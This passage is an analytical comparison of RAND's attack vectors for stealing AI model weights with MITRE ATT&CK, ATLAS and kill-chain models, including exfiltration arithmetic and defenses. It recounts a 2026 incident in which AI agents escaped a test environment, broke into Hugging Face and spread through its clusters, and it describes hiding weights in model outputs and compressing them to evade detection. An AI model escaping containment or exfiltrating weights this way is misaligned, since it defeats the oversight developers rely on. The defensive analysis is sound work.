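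Social engineering was a poor match until April 2026. RAND defines it broadly, as influencing employees to do things that would allow an attack, but ATT&CK had only narrower techniques, such as Phishing and Impersonation. Version 19 then added a Social Engineering technique, with Impersonation and Email Spoofing under it, that is close to RAND's category. Its definition, given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, covers persuading people to reset passwords, change their login protections, approve payments or disclose information, whether by email, by phone or through a help desk.

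### Breaking the lock or going around it

ATT&CK has good matches for the category "undermining the access control system itself" when the attack is on one organization's systems. RAND mentions intruders who alter login software so that it saves the passwords people type, which ATT&CK covers under Modify Authentication Process. The SolarWinds attackers forged the tokens that prove a user's identity to Microsoft's cloud, a technique ATT&CK lists as Forge Web Credentials.

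An attacker can also steal a third party's secret that the victim's systems rely on. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates proving the identity of websites, and produced false ones that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020) includes stealing website certificates and the certificates used to sign software. MITRE treats this theft as preparation for a later attack, while RAND lists it as an attack vector because it can defeat the victim's protection without the attacker stealing the victim's own keys.

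The match fails for flaws planted in products or standards that everybody uses. One of RAND's examples is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in which the US National Security Agency allegedly placed a backdoor. ATT&CK has no obvious counterpart to rigging a standard, probably because it describes what intruders do to a particular organization, and whoever rigs a standard may do so years before choosing any target. RAND considers such backdoors extremely difficult for anyone without influence over standards or technical infrastructure, so this gap matters mainly to a developer that wants to withstand the most capable states.

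The three vectors for bypassing the security system are weaknesses, so they need translating into actions before they can match anything in ATT&CK. *Using MITRE ATT&CK® to Describe Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, offers a method. Suppose a system sends unencrypted passwords over the network. An intruder could listen to the network (Network Sniffing), obtain the passwords (Unsecured Credentials) and log in with them (Valid Accounts). The center found that it is usually unreasonable to go beyond three steps, because an intruder with a working account has too many options to list.

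The method works well when a flaw leads to a predictable attack, but it loses some of what RAND is warning about. Attackers got into the software company Citrix, for example, by trying common passwords through an old email interface. RAND is concerned that such interfaces can remain open after a company has strengthened its main login. The ATT&CK label would be password spraying, which is accurate but would apply equally to an attempt on the main login page.

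Other bypasses hardly involve an attack. In 2017 attackers ransomed nearly 23,000 databases that their owners had left without a password. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because it had issued an access token with wider permissions than it intended. A leak of that size could contain an entire set of frontier weights. ATT&CK lists techniques for collecting data from cloud storage, but a company that searches its logs for hostile behavior may not notice a stranger using a link the company created.

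### Software supply chains

In a software supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with a product or code before the victim installs it. ATT&CK has long had a technique for this, Supply Chain Compromise, with separate sub-techniques for outside code and development tools, for finished software, and for hardware. RAND similarly separates the code that a company builds into its own programs from the services and equipment it uses. RAND's vector for vendors with access to information matches ATT&CK's Trusted Relationship technique.

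Most of RAND's examples would fit easily under these techniques. In 2018 someone added malicious code to a widely used JavaScript package, and people downloaded it eight million times before anyone noticed. Attackers also replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, the machine-learning software, and extracted data from the machines that installed it. RAND puts the PyTorch case in its AI-specific category, but ATT&CK's general technique describes it equally well.

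RAND defines supply chain attacks as intentional, but one of its examples is Log4Shell, an accidental flaw in a common piece of logging software that criminals later exploited. In ATT&CK, using such a flaw to break into a server would be Exploit Public-Facing Application. RAND's placement makes sense for someone listing outside code, who needs to worry about both accidents and sabotage, but it would mislead someone counting how often attackers tamper with software.

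ATT&CK has also added some of what RAND described. RAND's list of services and equipment includes the automated systems that test and assemble a company's code. An intruder who controls one can insert code into everything it produces. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18* (2025) reports that MITRE added techniques for these build systems in October 2025, along with techniques for cloud databases and for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Developers train and run models on clusters that depend on some of the same software.

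### The tactics that RAND leaves out

Mapping in the other direction, from ATT&CK tactics to the nine categories, exposes larger gaps. The table below covers the 15 tactics that MITRE lists for company networks and the cloud.

| ATT&CK tactic | RAND vectors |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (TA0043) | None |
| Resource Development (TA0042) | Individual zero-days; zero-days at scale; secret material undermining a protocol |
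| Initial Access (TA0001) | Many, including social engineering and supply chain attacks |
| Execution (TA0002) | Exploiting software flaws; prompt-triggered code execution |
| Persistence (TA0003) | None |
| Privilege Escalation (TA0004) | Expanding illegitimate access; code flaws in access control |
| Stealth (TA0005) | None |
| Defense Impairment (TA0112) | Few: code flaws in access control; evading physical access controls |
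| Credential Access (TA0006) | All four credential vectors, among others |
| Discovery (TA0007) | None |
| Lateral Movement (TA0008) | Few: expanding illegitimate access; reaching air-gapped networks |
| Collection (TA0009) | Few: less secure copies; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| Command and Control (TA0011) | None |
| Exfiltration (TA0010) | Few: air-gapped networks; side-channel attacks |
| Impact (TA0040) | None |

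Six ATT&CK tactics have no matching RAND vector: choosing and researching a target, keeping access, hiding (Stealth), learning the layout of a network (Discovery), controlling infected machines from outside, and causing damage. On the 2023 poster, these six tactics, with Defense Evasion in place of Stealth, contained 58 percent of the entries, counting a technique once for each tactic it appears under. Discovery alone had 31 techniques, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense still counted 31 in version 16.1.

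RAND knowingly left these activities out. Its vectors cover only what "directly" helps an attacker breach defenses and reach, access and remove the weights, and it acknowledges that they omit other parts of the kill chain. It says those parts influenced its security levels indirectly, through the judgment of the experts it consulted.

This accounts for Impact, because a thief does not need to damage anything. It also accounts for Stealth, Persistence, and Command and Control, which protect or prolong an intrusion but do not by themselves bring the intruder closer to the weights.

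The exclusion of Discovery is harder to justify. A thief inside a developer's network has to find out which servers hold the weights and which accounts can read them, and that surely brings the thief closer to the weights. RAND also included one form of preparation, having a stock of zero-days. Its rule broadly fits the list but doesn't account for every entry.

RAND's list of vectors also has an odd gap in exfiltration. It includes unusual ways of getting information out, such as sending it as ultrasound through a computer's internal speakers, but omits the most ordinary way, which is to send the files over the company's own internet connection. RAND's definition of its scope does mention removing the weights, and its protective measures address copying over the internet. RAND expects the size of the weights to make such copying easier to notice.

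RAND describes some of the missing tactics but doesn't list them as separate vectors. It notes that recruiters first look for vulnerable people with access, which is reconnaissance. It also describes malware on USB drives that went undetected for years on networks with no internet connection, which involves both stealth and persistence. These details would help someone add the missing stages. How much the missing stages matter to a defender depends on how the steps of a theft fit together.

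### When Defense Evasion became two tactics

A 2024 mapping of RAND's vectors to ATT&CK would have needed revision in April 2026, when MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Evasion had been ATT&CK's largest tactic, with 44 techniques in version 16.1. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), the split follows the attacker's intent. Stealth covers techniques that leave security tools running but failing to recognize the threat, while Defense Impairment covers disabling the tools, deleting their logs or interfering with the login process. Some techniques appear under both tactics because attackers often do both.

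The distinction is useful to defenders. In one version 19 technique, the attacker turns off the protection and then shows a fake Windows Security screen that reports everything as healthy. A team that waits for alerts will miss this because the alerts have stopped, so it needs a way to detect when a tool stops sending them.

The cost fell on people whose own work used the old numbers. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), from a company that sells software for investigating alerts, describes several kinds of change:

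- Stealth kept the number of Defense Evasion, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112.
- MITRE merged the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). The other sub-techniques received new numbers.
- Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T1211) kept its number but became Exploitation for Stealth. A new technique, Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687), covers exploits that break defenses.

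Retired numbers are less of a problem than TA0005 and T1211, which still work but now have narrower meanings. A search for T1562 will show that it is gone, but nothing would flag an outdated mapping to TA0005. For example, RAND's vector for code flaws in the access control system includes an attack that leaves a security system looking normal to its users while it applies weak protection or none. An analyst might reasonably have filed this attack under TA0005 in 2024. TA0005 now covers hiding, but the attack also breaks a defense, so the old mapping would be incomplete.

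MITRE published a conversion table that lists what happened to each technique, and D3 Security points out that most technique numbers stayed the same. But the table cannot settle every case, because someone has to decide for each rule mapped to T1211 whether the attacker meant to hide or to break something. Users also could not always postpone the work. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, Elastic's guide for users of its security software, says they can no longer map a custom rule to version 18 or earlier when they create or edit it.

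RAND's list has been much more stable. RAND revised the report once, in June 2024, to correct the formatting and add to the appendix, while ATT&CK has gone through five numbered versions since the catalog came out. A company that built its plans around the 38 vectors has had nothing to renumber, but it has also had no official notice of new kinds of attack, apart from a second report about a different asset. ATT&CK's April changes improved the match with RAND's list in one place by giving social engineering its own technique. A mapping between the two lists would need to state which ATT&CK version it uses, and someone would need to review it about twice a year, when MITRE usually publishes a new version.

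## Single steps and whole operations

Stealing a model's weights usually takes several steps in a row, such as getting into the network, gaining the right permissions, finding the weights and copying them out. RAND's vectors and ATT&CK's techniques describe such steps one at a time, while the kill chain describes how they follow one another. The sequence matters because a company that cannot block every step might still prevent the theft by blocking one.

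### How one blocked stage stops an intrusion

The kill chain's central claim is that an intruder has to complete all seven stages, so stopping any one of them stops the intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders detect the packaging of a malicious file and block its delivery. When they study the file, they find a zero-day they had no protection against. In March the group reuses the zero-day with new packaging and a new delivery route. It gets past the measures that worked in December, but another measure stops the attempt. By June the defenders can detect and block attacks at several stages, from weaponization to command and control.

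The defenders in this example benefit from the group's habits. Intruders reuse tools and servers because new ones cost money, so a defender who has studied one attempt can recognize parts of the next. For the same reason, Hutchins and colleagues criticize security vendors for concentrating on zero-days. A new exploit changes one stage, which helps the intruder little if the defender recognizes the other stages.

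Learning from earlier attempts works less well against the most capable attackers. RAND describes state operations that tailor their research to each target. Such a team may attack an AI developer once, with tools nobody has seen before, so the defender would have no earlier attempt to study.

The order of the stages also helps investigators. If a defender first notices an intruder at the command and control stage, the five earlier stages must already have succeeded. Hutchins and colleagues want analysts to work backward and reconstruct each one, because a company that does not know how the malicious code arrived cannot block the same delivery next time. They consider failed attempts equally worth studying.

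### Skipped stages, repeated stages and late starters

All this depends on each stage being necessary. Microsoft objects that attackers have changed their methods since 2011 and do not always go through every stage. A control at a skipped stage will not stop the attack.

Fireworks, a company that provides AI systems and tools to other businesses, had a breach of this kind in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals attacked a cloud provider hosting the company's research and development machines. A day later they used the provider to reach those machines and gained access to internal data, billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. The attack on the provider may have gone through all seven stages of the kill chain. For Fireworks, the attack began near the end of the chain, when the intruders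 arrived from its supplier's systems, so a filter on the company's email would not have caught it.

An insider starts even later, because an engineer who already has permission to read the weights does not need to break in or use malicious software. Such an engineer therefore avoids most of the controls on the first six stages. Hutchins and colleagues mention other researchers who had built staged models for malicious insiders. A staged model can therefore still cover insiders, but Lockheed Martin's seven stages do not fit them well.

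The seven stages also assume malware. Hutchins and colleagues write that an intruder "must develop a payload to breach a trusted boundary." The payload is the malicious code the intruder sends. Many of RAND's vectors for credentials and for bypassing security don't need one, so they don't fit naturally into the early stages.

In a large network, an intruder may repeat the same steps dozens of times, exploring one machine, stealing credentials from it and moving to the next. Lockheed Martin's model puts all of this into its last stage, so it gives a defender little help with what may be most of the operation.

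Paul Pols developed the Unified Kill Chain partly in response to these problems. It began as his Leiden University thesis, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, about a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. His case studies contradicted the assumption that attacks follow a fixed sequence. Pols points out that an attacker who bypasses a phase also bypasses the security controls that belong to it.

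His model groups its 18 phases into three larger ones: gaining an initial foothold, spreading through the network, and acting on objectives. The middle group covers the moves an intruder repeats inside a network, such as pivoting, which means using one compromised machine to reach others that are not directly accessible. A boundary that the intruder has to pivot across is a choke point, and a control there can affect many different attacks.

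This answers the objection about repetition well, but it concedes the one about necessity. If attackers can bypass phases, the order is only a typical pattern, and blocking a phase stops an attacker only if there is no way around it. Defenders can expect less from Pols's version than from Lockheed Martin's, but it is closer to how intrusions work.

Attack Flow, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, records the order of events in a particular operation instead of prescribing a general order. MITRE Engenuity's *Attack Flow v2.2.7* (2022) defines it as a language for describing how adversaries "combine and sequence" techniques. An analyst draws the attacker's actions as boxes and connects them through conditions and decision points. For example, the condition "the intruder has an administrator's password" might follow from either a deceptive phone call or a cracked password file.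 The analyst leaves out any stage the attacker skipped and includes a repeated action as many times as it happened.

Cunningham and Robbins (2026) explain in *Attack Flow* why a list of techniques is not enough. Such a list may show an investigator that someone gained a foothold, explored, moved to another system and took data, but not which action made the next one possible or where a defender could have interrupted the attack. Version 4 of Attack Flow, which they announced in July 2026, supports ATLAS as well as ATT&CK, so an analyst can draw one flow that includes both ordinary intrusion techniques and AI-specific ones. It also suggests techniques that often occur with those already in the diagram. The analyst still has to check the suggestions against the evidence, since a suggested technique may not have occurred this time.

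Attack Flow does not support RAND's vectors as a framework, so an analyst who wants to include a bribe or an armed break-in has to describe it without a ready-made technique.

Comparing diagrams of several past attacks can show which steps recur, although a diagram of one attack does not show what the next attacker will do. In its training slides on Attack Flow, MITRE Engenuity advises defenders to focus on techniques at the start of a flow and on choke points, rather than try to defend against every technique.

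### A 2026 intrusion in three vocabularies

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the attack accidental. OpenAI attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally. Hugging Face reported no theft of weights, but someone trying to steal a model could have taken many of the same steps.

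The agents first got out of OpenAI's environment through an unknown flaw in software that supplied them with code packages. They then took over a sandbox (an isolated space for running code) at another company and used it as a base. OpenAI later found that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials belonging to additional companies.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset then exploited two flaws in the company's data processing to run the agents' code on one of its machines. The agents gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for cloud services and computing clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

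The table applies the definitions of RAND, MITRE and Lockheed Martin to these accounts, with Hugging Face as the target. Some placements are debatable. For instance, the flaws in data processing could count as ordinary zero-days or as flaws in machine-learning software.

| Step | RAND vector | ATT&CK tactic | Kill-chain stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over an outside sandbox as a base | None | Resource Development | None |
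| Using other companies' exposed credentials | Exploitation of exposed credentials | Resource Development | None |
| Making a machine run code hidden in a dataset | Vulnerabilities in the ML stack, or individual zero-days | Initial Access; Execution | Weaponization; delivery; exploitation |
| Directing the attack from outside | None | Command and Control | Command and control |
| Exploring the internal network | None | Discovery | Actions on objectives |
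| Gaining control of the underlying machine | Expanding illegitimate access | Privilege Escalation | Actions on objectives |
| Collecting cloud and cluster credentials | Expanding illegitimate access | Credential Access | Actions on objectives |
| Moving into other clusters | Expanding illegitimate access | Lateral Movement | Actions on objectives |
| Arranging to keep access | None | Persistence | Installation |
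| Copying data out | None | Collection; Exfiltration | Actions on objectives |
| Cleaning up traces | None | Stealth or Defense Impairment | None |

ATT&CK has a tactic for every row, while RAND has no vector for six of the 11 and uses the same vector for three of the other five. A company director could still learn the main points from RAND's version: a flaw in data processing let the attackers in, and they were able to widen their access from there. An engineer writing detection rules would need the ATT&CK column.

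Five rows fall into the kill chain's last stage, and the events did not follow the chain's order. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places command and control on the first day, reconnaissance on the second and persistence on the last. Part of the mismatch is terminology. Lockheed Martin uses "reconnaissance" for choosing and researching a target, while the agents were exploring a network they had already entered. The late persistence is a real difference, because in Lockheed Martin's order the intruder secures lasting access before taking control from outside.

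The intrusion also shows that blocking one method can leave a stage open. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways in, so if the company had fixed only one of the flaws beforehand, the agents could have used the other. Hutchins and colleagues are right that an intrusion fails if nothing gets through a necessary stage, but a single patch rarely blocks every way through.

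AI agents make this difference more important because they can try so many alternatives. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the company's logs, contains 17,613 actions over five calendar days, with a peak on the third. In an assessment quoted by Willison, Hugging Face says such agents increase both the number of paths an attacker can test and "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced." Each failed path is a broken chain, which delays an attacker only briefly if it can quickly build another.

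Hugging Face closed both paths, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The new alerts can help even if nobody predicted the intruder's method, as long as staff notice the intruder before the operation is over.

### Why feasibility scores do not give the chance of a theft

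RAND acknowledges that assessing attack vectors separately, as a subset of the kill chain, cannot capture attackers' abilities in other parts of the chain or their ability "to creatively string these attack vectors together." The second ability accounted for much of the damage at Hugging Face, where the flaws in data processing gave the agents access to one machine, which they used to gain access to several clusters.

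Combining RAND's feasibility scores, for instance by multiplying the score for a break-in by the score for a later step, would not make up for this. The scores run from 1 to 5 and are rough summaries of expert opinion, not probabilities, so the product would be meaningless. Converting them into percentages would not help either, because of what RAND asked the experts to estimate.

RAND counts a step as successful if it advances the theft, even if several more attacks are still needed. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions, for example, does not count because it doesn't advance the theft. A high score therefore means that an attacker can probably make progress this way, but it does not measure how much of the theft would remain.

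The experts also had to account for any earlier attacks that a step requires. For example, if an attacker can reach a machine only with a stolen password, the score for attacking the machine already includes the difficulty of stealing the password. Multiplying that score by the one for password theft would count that difficulty twice.

Each score describes the most capable attacker in a class for that vector. The OC3 class includes both criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The score for exploiting a zero-day might describe the hackers, while the score for getting into a server room might describe an employee. Multiplying the two scores would describe an attacker with both strengths, who may not exist. RAND also assumes an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-protected developer cannot use the scores to estimate its own risk.

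To calculate the chance of a theft, an analyst needs conditional probabilities, that is, the chance that each step succeeds if all the earlier ones have. Take an invented case with three steps: getting into the network, gaining access to the weights and copying them out. If each has a conditional probability of 0.5, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

One chain in eight succeeds, although an attacker has an even chance at every step. This is the kill chain's argument in numbers. But suppose that the attacker has four such chains, and that they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the others. Each fails with probability 0.875, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

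1 − 0.875⁴ ≈ 0.41

With 20 independent chains, the figure would be about 0.93. RAND likewise notes that its scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher if many attempts are likely.

Suppose the company can afford one new control, which reduces an attacker's chance of succeeding at a step from 0.5 to 0.1. The control's value depends on which step the company applies it to.

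| Where the company puts the control | Chance for each affected chain | Chance that at least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.125 | 0.41 |
| On a step in only one chain | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| On a step that all four chains include | 0.025 | 0.10 |

The same control reduces the risk by about 0.07 in one place and by more than 0.3 in the other. This difference is a reason to put controls at choke points and to draw whole operations, because a list of separate vectors does not show which step most routes share.

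The last row assumes that the chains are independent, so that each one is a fresh test of the control. They are not independent if all four depend on a single checkpoint that either works or fails for all of them. If the checkpoint has a 0.5 chance of failing, and the attacker has a 0.25 chance of completing the other two steps in each chain, the chance of a theft is 0.5 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 0.34. Adding more chains can never raise it above 0.5, because no chain can succeed unless the checkpoint fails.

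Controls can depend on one another as well. If two of a company's safeguards rely on the same administrator account, someone who steals that account defeats both. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would then make the company look much safer than it is. One of the lessons OpenAI drew from the Hugging Face incident was that security controls need to be independent of one another.

### Copying out a terabyte

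For most kinds of stolen data, the last step is short. A thief can send a password or a confidential document in moments, so a defender who notices the intruder only then is usually too late. This is partly why Hutchins and colleagues want to move detection to earlier stages. Weights are so large, though, that copying them out may take long enough for the defender to step in.

The time needed is the size of the data divided by the rate at which the thief can send it:

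time = size ÷ rate

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, about 31 billion times the size of a 256-bit encryption key. Sending a terabyte at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second takes about 93 days.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | About 250,000 years |
| 1 megabit per second | Less than a thousandth of a second | About 93 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | Less than a millionth of a second | About 2 hours |

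A very slow leak, such as some of the side channels in RAND's catalog, is too slow to steal the weights directly but fast enough to steal an encryption key. A thief who obtained the encrypted weights some other way could then use the key to decrypt them. A defender who assessed the two steps separately might dismiss the slow leak as harmless.

The rate in the formula is the total over all the machines the thief controls. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a thief who controls 10,000 servers and sends a different part of the weights from each. At 1 megabit per second per server, the thief would take a terabyte in about 13 minutes, before anyone could react. They contrast this with a theft that takes days or weeks, which gives security staff time to intervene, and a theft that takes months or years, by which time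 the model may no longer be worth much.

A model that serves customers has to send out answers, so the company cannot cut its outgoing connection. A thief who controls the server might hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Limiting total outgoing traffic to what customers need would slow this theft, and the same limit would apply to every other attack over that connection.

#### Making the weights smaller

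Compression reduces the other number in the formula. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those models must stay fast and accurate while compressed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief's copy does not have to meet this requirement. The thief can compress the weights much further, then repair the damage with additional training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

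They tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to about a sixteenth of its size, and after retraining, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower. The retraining used a billion tokens, around 0.01 percent of the original training data. A model with random weights that received the same training did no better than chance, so the compressed weights must have preserved most of the model's knowledge.

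Brown and colleagues estimate that attackers could compress a model's weights by 16 to 100 times, with better support for the lower end of that range. Their most extreme figure, 160 times for a model with 70 billion parameters, is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and they say only that it may be possible. They also found that larger models seemed easier to compress, which is a concern for developers of frontier models.

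They also estimate how compression affects the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed. If the defender has the same probability *p* of noticing the theft each day, and the theft takes *T* days, that chance is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The table applies this formula to a terabyte sent at 1 megabit per second, assuming a 5 percent chance of detection per day.

| Compression | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
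|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | Under 1 percent |
| 16 times | 6 | About 74 percent |
| 100 times | 1 | About 95 percent |

These percentages apply only to the last step in the chain, because Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights. The fixed daily chance of detection is also a simplification, since a thief who sends more data per day would presumably be easier to notice.

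#### Checking the model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues look for data hidden in a model's answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, so a second, trusted computer can repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same answer. Small differences in how computers do arithmetic cause some mismatches even when no one has hidden data. A thief who hides data has to change tokens, and can avoid suspicion only by keeping those changes within the normal range of mismatches.

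In tests on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, this left a thief little room to hide stolen data. For the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing information without detection, slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200. By the paper's estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

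That estimate is for uncompressed weights. If a thief could also compress them by a factor of 16, the 200 days would fall to about 12 or 13, and a factor of 100 would reduce it to two. Nobody has tested the combination on a frontier model, but the arithmetic suggests that a developer should plan around the compressed size of its weights rather than their size on its servers.

Answer checking covers only one route. It does not help if the thief finds a backup on another server, and it requires a checking computer that the thief does not control. Brown and colleagues also exclude an insider with a USB drive, who does not need the network.

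Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress or to find, but they favor a third defense, forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that help investigators trace a stolen copy to its source. Watermarks require few resources and are fairly hard to remove. They become useful only after the thief has the weights, so they do not interrupt the chain, but they may discourage a thief who expects investigators to examine the stolen copy.

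## What evidence an attack needs before it is listed

Very few thefts of a leading model's weights are publicly known, so a catalog that listed only proven thefts would be almost empty. But a catalog that accepted every plausible attack could grow without limit. MITRE and RAND chose different rules between these two extremes.

### The rules for ATT&CK, ATLAS and the RAND catalog

MITRE bases ATT&CK mainly on attacks that have happened. Strom and colleagues write that its content comes largely from public reports about advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, often working for a state, that stay inside a target's network for a long time. They want to keep out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little. But they do not require a public report in every case. They sort the evidence for a technique into four grades:

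- Reported: public sources describe real attackers using it.
- Reported, non-public: only private sources describe its use, but public sources show that the technique exists.
- Underreported: attackers are probably using it, but the evidence is hard to collect or share, for instance because it would expose a source.
- Unreported: no source, public or private, describes its use. This grade can include methods published by red teams, the testers who attack an organization with its permission.

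MITRE decides case by case whether to accept underreported and unreported techniques. It considers how credible the source is, how useful the technique would be, and how likely adversaries are to use it. Strom and colleagues defend using red-team research on the grounds that adversaries have copied published techniques before. So ATT&CK is mostly a record of observed behavior, as it is usually described, but an entry does not always mean that someone has seen an attacker use the technique.

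The rule is stricter when MITRE lists a technique under a named group. MITRE should then cite a public source that readers can check, and it does not accept leaked or classified material as evidence. It also considers whether the source has been reliable in the past, whether other sources agree, and whether the analysis draws conclusions that its evidence doesn't support.

MITRE accepts weaker evidence for ATLAS but labels how strong it is. Version 2026.07 of the *ATLAS* (2020) data file marks techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. These labels mean roughly that research indicates the attack would work, someone has shown it working, or a real attacker has used it. MITRE's FiGHT, a database of threats to 5G phone networks, has a similar scale of theoretical, proof of concept and observed.

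The ATLAS labels measure how well people have documented an attack, not how hard it is to carry out. Searching journals and conference proceedings for details of a target's AI is only Feasible, while searching preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, is Demonstrated, though anyone with a web browser can do both. A broad technique can also have a higher label than one of its sub-techniques. For example, acquiring public AI artifacts is Realized, but its sub-technique of acquiring public datasets is Demonstrated.

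RAND collected possible vectors from the literature and from its experts, then looked for evidence that each had succeeded in a real attack on a digital system. It accepted a vector on any one of three grounds:

1. RAND found evidence of successful use in the real world.
2. A majority of the experts who commented on the vector considered it "nascent but likely." Several of the AI-specific vectors qualified this way.
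3. Multiple experts testified that real attacks had occurred but that the evidence was not public. This applied to a small number of advanced vectors used by some states.

| List | What is enough for an entry | What readers can see of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Usually public reports of real use; sometimes private reports or published red-team research | Named groups, software and campaigns, with references |
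| ATLAS | Real use, a demonstration, or research showing that the attack is feasible | A maturity label on the technique |
| RAND catalog | Real use against some digital system, a majority of commenting experts, or testimony from several experts | Examples in an appendix, without a label for the ground of admission |

RAND's use of testimony as a ground for listing an attack resembles ATT&CK's non-public grades. But MITRE's "Reported, non-public" grade requires public knowledge that the technique exists, whereas RAND could in principle accept a method that only its witnesses had heard of. Readers cannot check such testimony, although the six government specialists RAND interviewed would be well placed to know about secret operations.

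A majority of experts is a weaker ground for listing an attack than it may sound. Most of RAND's experts gave feedback on only a minority of the vectors when they estimated feasibility. If they were equally selective when RAND chose the vectors, three of the 32 experts could form a majority if only five commented on a vector.

MITRE's CAPEC, a catalog of common attack patterns, offers another model. Strom and colleagues refer readers to it for a list of attack vectors against software. CAPEC describes methods of attack in general, with less emphasis on which groups have used them. That suits a developer who wants to find weaknesses before an attacker does, but it does not show which attacks are most likely.

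### What a list of proven weight thefts would contain

RAND counts one certain leak and one arguable one, and in both cases the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model, which may be why RAND was less sure about counting this leak.

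Neither the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face nor the one at Fireworks is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. Hugging Face reported no such theft, and the published account of the Fireworks breach mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" without specifying weights.

A list based only on the two leaks would have a single entry, for someone who has permission to hold a copy of the weights and passes it on. That is a useful warning for a developer that shares its weights with researchers or customers. But a developer that keeps them on its own servers would learn almost nothing, and might even conclude that its weights were safe, because the list would omit stolen passwords, software flaws, bribery and tampered hardware.

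RAND therefore relies mostly on attacks against other targets. It infers that what worked against a bank, a hotel company or a government agency would also work against an AI developer. This inference is strong when the attack depends little on what the target stores. In the 2014 attack on Sony, for example, the attackers' malware spread between machines by guessing passwords, and a guessed password opens a server whether it holds films or weights.

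The inference is weaker when an attack's success depends on what the thief is trying to steal. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room by measuring electrical signals with equipment that cost $3,000. Like other slow leaks, this is evidence that keys could be stolen, but not that the weights could be copied directly. RAND's example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a data facility in Chicago, where attackers incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. The attackers showed that they could get in and carry out hardware, but a thief after weights would also need to find the right machines and get past any encryption.

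The evidence is weakest for the AI-specific vectors. Many of RAND's examples are flaws that researchers found, with no known criminal use. One of these, LeftoverLocals, disclosed in January 2024, allowed a malicious program to read data from a graphics chip's memory, which might include weights. RAND warns against taking comfort from the scarcity of real cases, because new and quickly developed infrastructure is probably more vulnerable than older systems. This expectation is reasonable, but it is a different kind of support from a report of an actual attack.

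Strom and colleagues had considered fields with few or no known attackers, such as building control systems. They say that a compiler can still apply ATT&CK's method there, but may have to include many behaviors that are theoretical or were developed by red teams. They consider such a model valid and potentially useful, though they would not call it an ATT&CK model. Weight theft was in much the same position when RAND published its catalog, so RAND's willingness to include unproven attacks departs less from MITRE's thinking than the two rules suggest. MITRE objects to mixing such entries into a database that people use as a record of real adversaries.

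### Why a lack of known cases proves little about states

The main argument for listing unobserved attacks is that the best attackers are the least likely to be observed. RAND reports that many of its national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. It concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would "systematically underestimate" how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are.

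History gives some support to this. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, when the US National Security Agency already knew about it. A catalog of publicly observed attacks written in 1980 would have left it out. An export version of TETRA, a radio encryption standard used by police forces, had a backdoor from 1995, but the public learned of it only in 2023. For zero-day software flaws, an earlier RAND study found a median of five years between discovery by an exploit developer and detection by an outsider.

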